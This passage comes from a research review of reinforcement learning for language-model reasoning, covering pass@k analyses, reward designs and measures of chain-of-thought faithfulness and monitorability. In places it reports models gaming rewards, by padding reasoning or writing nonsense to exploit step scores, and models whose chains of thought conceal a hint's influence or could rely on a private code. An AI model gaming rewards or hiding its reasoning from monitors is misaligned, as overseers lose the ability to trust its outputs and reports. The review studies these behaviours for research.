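Another reply, from Liu, Diao and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), is that the experiments were too short. *ProRL* describes a method for keeping reinforcement learning stable over much longer runs. As Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarize the argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, earlier experiments may have stayed within a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. *ProRL* reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also some losses in pass@k.

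Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, tested its 1.5-billion-parameter models on 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and up to 2,048 at each of the others. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The seven other trained models they compared also lost more questions than they gained, although some by only a few.

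The results varied a great deal between tasks. Wu and colleagues also gave the first ProRL model a set of puzzles, some of which ProRL's authors had singled out as hard for the starting model:

| Puzzle | Starting model, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k tested | Starting model, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
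| Transforming rows of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The comparison on the dice puzzles depends heavily on k. At k = 2,048, the starting model had solved 54% of them and ProRL had solved them all, so training seemed to have made nearly half the puzzles newly solvable. But by k = 8,192, the starting model had solved them all too. The gap between the models on graph colouring was also narrowing when the test stopped.

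ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection, and the starting model often gave answers in a format the checker did not expect. Wu and colleagues corrected for the format mismatch before counting, but they still suspect that some of ProRL's remaining advantage comes from better formatting, and some from combining partly reliable skills more dependably.

They also compared reinforcement learning with SFT, using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same problems. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% at k = 1, above SFT at 36.0%. At k = 256 it scored 55.2%, below both SFT at 66.9% and the starting model at 63.2%.

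### Counting only sound reasoning

All these comparisons could overstate the starting model's reasoning ability if it often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right answer.

Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Another language model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of the doubtful cases by hand.

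On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up as usual. Under the stricter count, it stayed clearly behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger for the 2025 problems, which came out after the starting model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized their solutions. On two easier benchmarks the models differed little at large k, and on Minerva there was no improvement.

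This weakens the sharpening view for difficult problems with answers that are easy to guess. Yue and colleagues found sound chains of reasoning for most of the hard AIME problems their starting model solved, which is hard to reconcile with this result, but they could check only a handful. The judge may also make mistakes, and it assesses only whether the written derivation is valid, not whether the model relied on it.

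A computer program is much harder to guess because it has to pass a series of tests. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, up to k = 1,024. Wu and colleagues tested the same pair of models on two versions of the benchmark at k = 2,048 and found almost no difference. The starting model scored 62.8% and 64.1%, and the trained model scored 62.5% and 63.4%.

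### Where the gain at the first attempt comes from

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined what changes when pass@1 rises. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yang compared 20 published models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem and a fixed limit on length. A model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero, so part of a gain may come from finishing within the limit.

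Let f₀ and f₁ be the shares of attempts that the starting and trained models finish, and let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of those finished attempts that are correct. The gain in pass@1 then splits into two parts:

$$f_1a_1 - f_0a_0 = \underbrace{(f_1-f_0)\,a_1}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_0\,(a_1-a_0)}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 54%. Getting finished attempts right more reliably would add 6 points on its own, and finishing more attempts then adds the other 18.

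Yang separates out a third part, called reach. It is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of the trained model's advantage disappeared when the starting model could write more. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting model's score rose from 44% to 80% when it could write 64,000 tokens, compared with the trained model's 68% at the 4,000-token limit.

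Sixteen of the 20 models were trained from a starting model that already finished nearly all its attempts within the limit used in training. Their gains on physics came mostly from reliability, which rose in all 16, by about three percentage points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when given more attempts, or the trained model did not repeat its success. In a separate sample of problems that the starting model solved only sometimes, a language model identified 26 steps that had made the trained model's derivations succeed. All 26 also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts, though it often failed to complete them.

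These results support the sharpening view for models of this type. But all 20 starting models had already learned to write long chains of thought, many of them from a stronger model's examples, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not had SFT. Its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model answer the problems again, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens but raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from GRPO.

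The trained model usually began with the word "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Most of the rest came from later tokens. When the researchers kept that opening but used the starting model's most likely token wherever the two models differed, pass@1 reached only 14.7%.

So training may change a model's reasoning at a few points and leave the rest of its writing much the same. This complicates another finding from Yue and colleagues. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had low perplexity for the starting model, meaning that it gave their tokens high probability on average. That average can be high even when a response includes a few decisive tokens that the starting model would seldom choose.

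It is still unclear whether those few choices amount to new reasoning. Each one affects everything that follows, and the mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the starting model's own. The trained model may have learned a new method or, as Park and colleagues found with arithmetic puzzles, when to use a familiar one.

The mixed method also kept more variety. At k = 256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, although their pass@1 scores were close. A model can therefore reach similar accuracy without losing all the variety that reinforcement learning removes.

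### A task on which the trained model stayed ahead

The clearest exception to the usual pattern is in *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its models read a programming problem and write a formal specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The specification defines the valid inputs and correct outputs precisely enough for a computer to check.

The researchers taught a 27-billion-parameter model the task with SFT, then applied reinforcement learning. On 300 test problems, pass@1 rose from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved.

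The starting model was still improving at k = 256, but more slowly. The last three doublings of k added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points. If each further doubling added about a third less than the one before, its score would level off at around 91%, though three figures are weak evidence for such a projection.

Lucky guesses probably do not explain the gap. Experts reviewed 100 of the trained models' specifications that had passed the automatic checks and confirmed 90.

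But unlike a plain outcome reward, this one gave a specification partial credit for passing some of the checks, so the model could learn from groups in which every attempt failed. About 37% of its groups on this task had no full success, and the model would have learned nothing from them with a pass-or-fail reward. The reward also relied on other language models as judges, and the model practised repairing its failed attempts using error messages and the judges' comments. Some of what it learned may have come from that feedback.

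The result may also depend on the task. According to Wang and colleagues, *ProRL* also reported the largest expansion on tasks where the starting model was weak. Many of the results in favour of sharpening come from mathematics, which the starting models had been trained on much more.

### What a pass@k curve can show

A pass@k curve records whether the checker accepted an answer. If the starting model catches up at some k, training has not increased the number of problems the model can solve in k attempts. The two models may still have solved them in different ways. For example, the count of solved problems stays the same if the trained model uses macro steps on a problem that the starting model solved one rule at a time.

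If the trained model stays ahead of the base model, that shows a gap only up to the largest k tested. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row give 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. The true rate could still be high enough for reinforcement learning to find a success and build on it.

Raising k further does not settle the question. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even a program choosing tokens at random would write a correct solution. Very large values also make it more likely that a lucky guess or a checker error will be counted as a solution. A comparison is therefore most informative when researchers test many values of k, check the reasoning as well as the answer, and compare the two models' results on each problem.

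AI systems also proved several long-open mathematical results in 2026, many of them with machine-checked proofs, so these systems can produce valid reasoning that nobody had written down before. But their success reflects pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the computing power available while they worked on the problems, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same problems to the same model from just before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts.

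## Which reward designs produce valid new reasoning?

GRPO learns only from differences in score between attempts, so a pass-or-fail reward often teaches the model nothing on hard problems, where every attempt fails. Researchers have tried to create useful differences in score by rewarding partial success, valid steps, or solving a problem at least once in several attempts. These designs can produce valid new reasoning, but mostly when the starting model has the necessary knowledge and invalid reasoning is unlikely to receive the full reward.

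### When every attempt fails

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in one mathematics training set. The researchers then collected problems on which the model had failed all 128 attempts. After enough ordinary reinforcement learning, it earned some reward on about 6% of them.

Two methods were designed to make the model explore more. One added a bonus for less predictable text, and the other allowed larger updates towards rare successes. Both made the model's output increasingly random but did not increase the number of problems it could solve.

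Mixing in easier problems did not help either. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but its score levelled off lower than when it trained on hard problems alone. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it down a lot. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which the model keeps improving on problems where it already earns rewards, and those changes can hold back progress on others.

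POPE keeps the outcome reward but gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. It uses the shortest opening from which the starting model succeeds at least once, then trains the model on the problem both with and without that opening. The model is never trained to reproduce the human text. After training, it solved 10% more of the hard problems, and its pass@1 on competition mathematics rose from 48% to 58%.

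The improvement carried over to problems given without the opening, apparently because the model often went back over the early steps. When the researchers told the model not to restate or refer to the opening, it solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it.

### Comparing successes with failures

When a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO can favour valid steps even though the reward never checks them. Abdulsalam and colleagues derive this from the advantages. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the step gives

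$$k_+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}} - k_-\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}} = \sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k_+}{n}-\frac{k_-}{G-n}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it. Training makes the step more likely if this difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take a group of eight attempts with two successes:

| Step | Successes containing it | Failures containing it | Difference in shares | Total advantage |
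|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | 1 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33 | −1.15 |
| Valid macro step | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | 1.00 − 0.17 = +0.83 | +2.89 |

GRPO lowers the probability of the invalid step, even though one of the two successful attempts contained it. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) discards the six failed attempts and trains the model to reproduce both successful ones in full, including the invalid step.

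This helps explain why RFT produced many more invalid steps than GRPO in the artificial language. A large share of RFT's shortcuts remained invalid throughout training, and RFT also found fewer macro steps and reused them less. Both methods had the same problems and the same number of attempts, so GRPO's advantage came from better selection rather than from trying more shortcuts.

The formula does not fully explain the gap, because RFT can also select against bad steps. In the example, the invalid step appeared in six of the eight attempts but in only one of the two successes, so copying the successes would also tend to make it rarer. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, the two methods change the model in the same direction, which may be why RFT did well early on. They attribute the later gap to RFT repeatedly copying small samples of successes,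 including any bad steps they contain.

GRPO also doesn't check whether a step is valid. An invalid step that appeared in both successes and only one failure would get the same +2.89 as the macro step. Outcome rewards therefore favour valid reasoning only to the extent that invalid steps lead to wrong answers. Invalid simplifications of a Boolean circuit often do, which may be why none of the successful circuit solutions relied on one. Outcome rewards are less effective at discouraging invalid steps when a model can guess the answer or reach it through errors that cancel out.

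### Partial credit followed by strict scoring

Partial credit can distinguish between attempts that all fail. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested partial credit on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. The model writes a small program that reads a string of coloured symbols and accepts or rejects it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept strings that contain a given pattern, such as GGRBB. The researchers invented the programming language and explained it in the prompt, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining.

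Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers then compared three ways of rewarding it on similar puzzles:

- With a reward only for passing every test, the model made no progress.
- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, it improved at first but levelled off after about 100 training steps. Fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test.
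- With partial credit first and the strict reward afterwards, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit probably stopped working because it also rewards programs that are nearly right. Suppose four programs pass 50%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the tests. Their GRPO advantages are about −1.69, +0.39, +0.39 and +0.91. Training therefore reinforces the two programs that pass 90%, even though they still contain mistakes, while strict scoring would reinforce only the correct program.

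Strict scoring could work after the first stage because full successes no longer had to be common. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total, so a success rate of 1 in 500 would give GRPO one or two successes to reinforce per step.

Practice on puzzles about matching repeated patterns could replace the partial credit in preparing the model for the target family, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not help. On a harder family of puzzles, the model did not write a single fully correct program, even with partial credit.

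A program that passes every test is good evidence of a working method. But the reward applies only to the program, so the reasoning the model writes beforehand could still contain errors.

Partial credit was much less successful in chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. One reward gave 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The other was the probability of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a separate chess network that could solve 95.4% of the puzzles.

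The graded reward usually worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing from the strict one. But all the models plateaued at solving 25–30% of puzzles or fewer, compared with 66.5% for chess models with an Elo rating of 1800. Training two of the models beforehand on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough but did not raise the level at which they plateaued.

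The cause may have been a lack of basic chess knowledge. Hwang and colleagues asked six models, including the three they had trained, to write down the position after one to five given moves. None of them got it right. When the models had to choose the better of two moves, their accuracy ranged from 12.7% to 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The position test requires exact chess notation, so it may exaggerate how little the models knew. Still, Hwang and colleagues point out that another language model reached an Elo rating of 1788 after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games, which suggests that missing knowledge was a large part of the problem.

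The Manufactoria puzzles required less prior knowledge because the prompt contained all the rules and the language had only a few commands. The chess experiments also used the graded and strict rewards separately, so they do not show whether switching from one to the other would have helped.

### Rewards for valid steps

Process rewards depend on the reasoning itself. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested them on computer-generated word problems, each with a complete list of the quantities needed to solve it. The researchers pretrained small models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14.

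They wanted to reduce reward hacking, which here means earning the reward through an invalid shortcut or a faulty chain of reasoning. Their mixed reward was

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{steps}}$$

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_steps is the share of intermediate quantities that the model derived correctly. A stricter version rewarded a correct answer only if every step was also correct.

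Here is how the rewards would treat three attempts at a problem with five steps, with α = 0.2:

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Mixed reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, 5 of 5 steps correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct answer, 2 of 5 steps correct | 1 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 4 of 5 steps correct | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

The mixed reward ranks the third attempt above the second, the reverse of their order under the outcome reward. The strict reward rejects both, but it makes success rarer, so training depends more on problems the model can sometimes solve.

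Including the steps in the reward raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced structural errors in the reasoning. The strict reward also improved results substantially. In these tests, the researchers counted an attempt as correct only if its steps were correct too, so they judged the models trained with process rewards by the same standard those models had been trained to meet.

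This type of check could also discourage valid new reasoning. It looks for each quantity in the reference solution, so a model that used a valid macro step to skip one would probably lose credit, and might get nothing under the strict reward. A check that accepted any valid combination of taught rules would avoid this. Abdulsalam and colleagues had such a check for their artificial language, but used it only to analyse the model's steps.

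Most real problems have no complete list of correct steps to check a model's reasoning against. A second model can be trained to score the reasoning instead, but *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models exploited such scores by writing nonsense or adding unnecessary steps.

A model can raise its score by padding its reasoning if the process reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, as it is in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). An attempt with three correct steps out of four scores 0.75. Adding four trivial but correct steps raises the score to 7/8, or 0.875, without fixing the mistake.

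Several proposals are meant to limit this kind of exploitation while keeping the benefits of step scores. The 2024 paper bounds the total reward so that a model cannot keep increasing its reward by adding steps. *VeriGate* uses the check on the final answer to control when the step scores count. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matches each scoring criterion to a particular step and normalizes rewards at each step, so that correct steps can earn credit and incorrect steps can lose it whether or not the attempt succeeds.

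### Rewards for pass@k

An ordinary outcome reward trains a model to succeed on each attempt. *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, from Google DeepMind, instead rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts, which encourages it to keep trying different approaches.

If n of G attempts succeed, the method's basic version gives each success a reward of k/G. Each failure gets

$$\frac{k}{G}\left[1-\frac{\binom{G-1-n}{k-1}}{\binom{G-1}{k-1}}\right]$$

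The term in brackets is the probability that k − 1 other attempts, picked at random from the group, include at least one success. A failed attempt therefore gets credit when it is likely to be in a set that contains a success.

With eight attempts and k = 4, the rewards are:

| Successes in the group | Reward for each success | Reward for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
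| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If five attempts succeed, every set of four contains at least one success, so the model has nothing more to learn from the problem and training can concentrate on harder ones. If none succeed, all the attempts score zero, as they would with an ordinary outcome reward.

The results were strongest on a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where ordinary training stalled. The experiments used a version of the reward with less random variation, and 16 attempts per problem:

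| Model and reward | Training puzzles solved at least once | Test pass@1 | Test pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary reward | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 8 | 84% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reward | 22% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 8 | 89% | 30% | 43% |

On mathematics problems, training Gemma with k = 8 raised its pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. In another run, starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps improved results for larger k without reducing pass@1.

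Qu and colleagues found the opposite on their hard problems, where larger values of k made the results worse. The disagreement may come from the choice of problems, since the starting model had failed each of theirs 128 times in a row, whereas ordinary training had found solutions to at least some of the ARC puzzles. A pass@k reward can help a model build on rare successes, but only once the model has had one. Like other outcome rewards, it also doesn't measure whether the reasoning steps are valid.

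### Scarce, noisy and self-generated rewards

Reliable rewards are not always available. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested training with few problems, many wrong answer labels, or rewards from the model itself. The study used only problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model always started with some chance of success.

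Eight problems were enough for some models to improve. The researchers measured when the reward on the training problems first reached 99% of its maximum, and how much accuracy on MATH-500, a separate mathematics benchmark, had improved by then:

| Model trained on eight mathematics problems | Training steps to reach 99% of maximum reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
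| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama learned the eight training problems fastest but improved least on new ones, which suggests that it was mostly memorizing answers.

In the wrong-label experiments, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama's results got worse once half were wrong. But its reward during mathematics training hardly changed, so it was apparently learning the wrong answers almost as easily as the right ones. Qwen's tolerance may be due more to its pretraining than to the reward. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones.

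The two rewards based on the model's own outputs were the least reliable. Rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts improved only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics, though a general Qwen model improved on science for a while. Its performance collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single answer, which maximized agreement. When the reward was the model's confidence in its own output, performance collapsed in every setting.

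Rahman and colleagues first suspected that the weaker models produced too little variety, but Llama's attempts at the eight mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's. The clearer difference was in what they call reasoning faithfulness. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought contained the information needed to justify its answer and was logically consistent with it. Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them more often than Qwen's did.

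This property is narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it does not show whether the model relied on the written reasoning.

To see whether better reasoning before reinforcement learning would help, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems. They trained one version on full reasoning followed by the solution, and another on the final solution alone. Some models also received an extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining before the fine-tuning.

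Fine-tuning on explicit reasoning was the only approach that produced substantial gains with eight problems or with majority voting. It also made the model's reasoning support its answers more often, and the reward on the training problems rose for longer before levelling off. The extra pretraining strengthened the effect, and with 70% wrong labels, explicit reasoning helped only when combined with that pretraining. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions produced modest gains with wrong labels and failed with eight problems and with majority voting.

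A likely explanation is that an outcome reward reinforces whatever the successful attempts contain. If those attempts contain steps that lead to the answer, the model can reuse the steps on other problems, whereas recalling an answer from memory teaches it little that it can use elsewhere. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the full reasoning also contained more tokens than the final solutions (about 1 billion compared with 0.27 billion) and taught the model to write much longer attempts.

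### What the successful designs share

All the designs that worked gave the model problems just beyond what it could do reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the problems used for reinforcement learning. After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, their models gained most from practising on problems with 11 to 14, which they could sometimes solve. This improved pass@128 even on problems with up to 20 operations. Practising on problems within the pretraining range, or with 17 to 20 operations, did not produce the same gains. POPE's solution openings and Manufactoria's partial credit can both be seen as ways of bringing a problem into this middle range.

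The models also already had the basic knowledge that the new reasoning required. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of a model's pretraining examples that were word problems in an unfamiliar setting. Reinforcement learning did not help the model apply its skills in that setting when the share was 0.1% or less. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, although those pretraining examples had used only two operations. The failures in chess fit the same pattern, as does the failure of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models to discover backward reasoning.

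Finally, full reward was hard to earn by accident. The model had to pass every test in the Manufactoria puzzles and get every step right in the word problems. In the artificial language, it was enough that attempts with invalid steps tended to fail more often. Partial credit and pass@k rewards worked best as preparation for a stricter reward, while rewards for agreement or confidence let the model score well without solving the problem.

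## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured?

Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, by checking for something that should be true if an explanation is faithful. For example, the model should mention a hint that changed its answer, and deleting reasoning it relied on should change the answer. Different tests often give conflicting results because an explanation can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

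More experiments cannot fully settle whether a model's explanation is faithful. In *SIFT* (2026), Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues prove that if two models respond identically to every change a tester makes, no test based on those responses can tell them apart. This holds even if the written reasoning produces the answer in one model and plays no part in the other.

### Three requirements for a faithful chain of thought

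Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route that information takes from the prompt P to the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters to the answer passes through the chain of thought C. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. This gives three requirements:

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
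|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | H(A \| C) is low | Someone who knows the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer |
| Complete | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | Once the chain is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer |
| Necessary | A depends causally on C | Changing the chain changes the answer |

A chain can meet some of these requirements but not others. For example, if a model takes its answer from a hint and then writes a tidy derivation, the chain is sufficient, but the model would have given the same answer without the chain.

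Even all three together do not guarantee an informative explanation. Suppose the whole chain is "The answer is 40", and the model copies 40 as its answer. The chain determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing 40 to 41 in the chain would change the answer. Yet the chain contains no reasoning. The definition covers how the model gets from the chain to the answer, but not how it arrived at the chain.

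### Planted hints

A planted-hint test checks for one kind of incompleteness, which is failing to mention a hint that changed the model's answer. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint towards a different answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, the score is the share in which its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early test of faithfulness in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked multiple-choice examples with the options reordered so that the correct one was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

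Later tests often use a more explicit hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested this hint and two subtler ones on three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought where the model switched its answer did not mention the hint.

They argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text cannot list every influence on a model's answer, and the steps it includes may still be ones the model used. When they replaced the chains that left out the hint with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly by changing the reasoning the model writes, even if the model never mentions the hint.

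Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the subtler hints, extra samples made little difference. The first model can therefore mention the professor hint, but that is little help to a user who sees only one chain.

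The test can also go wrong in the other direction, when the hint had no effect. The model might still write "the professor suggests C, and my calculation agrees", or it might switch answers by chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them.

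Even deciding whether a chain mentions a hint is difficult. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three ways of detecting mentions to the same chains and got faithfulness scores of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, so scores from studies that use different detection methods are not directly comparable.

### Cutting the chain short

A tester can check whether a model needs its chain of thought by cutting the chain short and making the model answer at once. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains after each sentence and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions.

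Yu and colleagues' causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a finer version of this test. It uses the probability of the answer, so it can register a change in confidence even when the answer stays the same. For a chain of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its final answer after seeing the question and only the first k tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

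JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has just two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else, so

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = h\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p)+h(q)}{2}$$

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

Take a question with five options and a chain of four steps, and treat each step as one token to keep the sum short. One model had decided on its answer before it wrote anything, and the other had not:

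| Steps kept | Decided beforehand: probability of final answer | Divergence | Not decided: probability of final answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| **CIR** | | **0.003** | | **0.319** |

A CIR near 0 means the model would have given almost the same answer at any point in the chain, while a high CIR means its answer depended on the later text.

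A model can score low even when it relied on its reasoning. If it solves the problem in the first tenth of the chain and spends the rest checking, only about a tenth of the terms in the average can be large. CIR will then be below about 0.1, even if the model needed those first lines to solve the problem. A high score can also be misleading, because a model might rely on a chain written in a private code that no reader could follow.

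Lanham and colleagues also changed the reasoning in other ways to look for problems that cutting would miss. They inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. In one AQuA problem, they changed 24% of 30% to 20% of 30%, and the model then worked out 6% instead of 7.2%. Because 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%, so the mistake changed its answer even though the correct 7.2% was available. They also reworded chains to check for information hidden in the phrasing, and replaced them with dots to check whether the extra computing time was enough to explain the benefit of reasoning. Accuracy was about the same with reworded chains, and the dots did not improve it, so the results supported neither explanation.

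Differences in ability complicate comparisons between models, because a model that can answer easily without a chain of thought tends to score low on any test of this type. Marasovic, Stringham and Bentham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, retested Lanham and colleagues' measure on other model families and found that it largely tracked the models' accuracy.

### Recovering the answer from the chain

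Yu and colleagues' sufficiency of reasoning (SR) uses a second model to test whether a chain is sufficient without the question. The tester first deletes the stated answer wherever it appears in the chain, so that the second model can't copy it. The second model then answers twice, once from the question and the edited chain and once from the edited chain alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ, and the tester averages the scores over many problems.

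A score near 1 means the question adds little to what the chain already contains. A score near 0 means the chain is too vague to determine an answer by itself, as when a model writes only "apply each operation in order and read off the result".

Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a chain with missing steps can still score well, since a capable second model may fill the gaps itself. At the extreme, a chain might only restate the question, and the second model would solve it from scratch. They therefore built a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question.

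The formula also compares the second model's two answers only with each other, not with the tested model's answer. A chain that consistently led the second model to a different answer from the tested model's would still score 1. And because SR depends only on the text, it cannot show whether the tested model used the chain.

### Monitor scores

People who read chains of thought for safety reasons usually want to know something specific, such as whether a hint influenced the answer or whether the model cheated on a test. Monitorability is how well a reader, often another language model, can detect such a property. A common measure is g-mean squared:

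$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

If a monitor detects 80% of the cases that have the property and correctly clears 90% of those that don't, its g-mean squared is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Accuracy is less informative when the property is rare. If 5% of responses involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its g-mean squared is 0.

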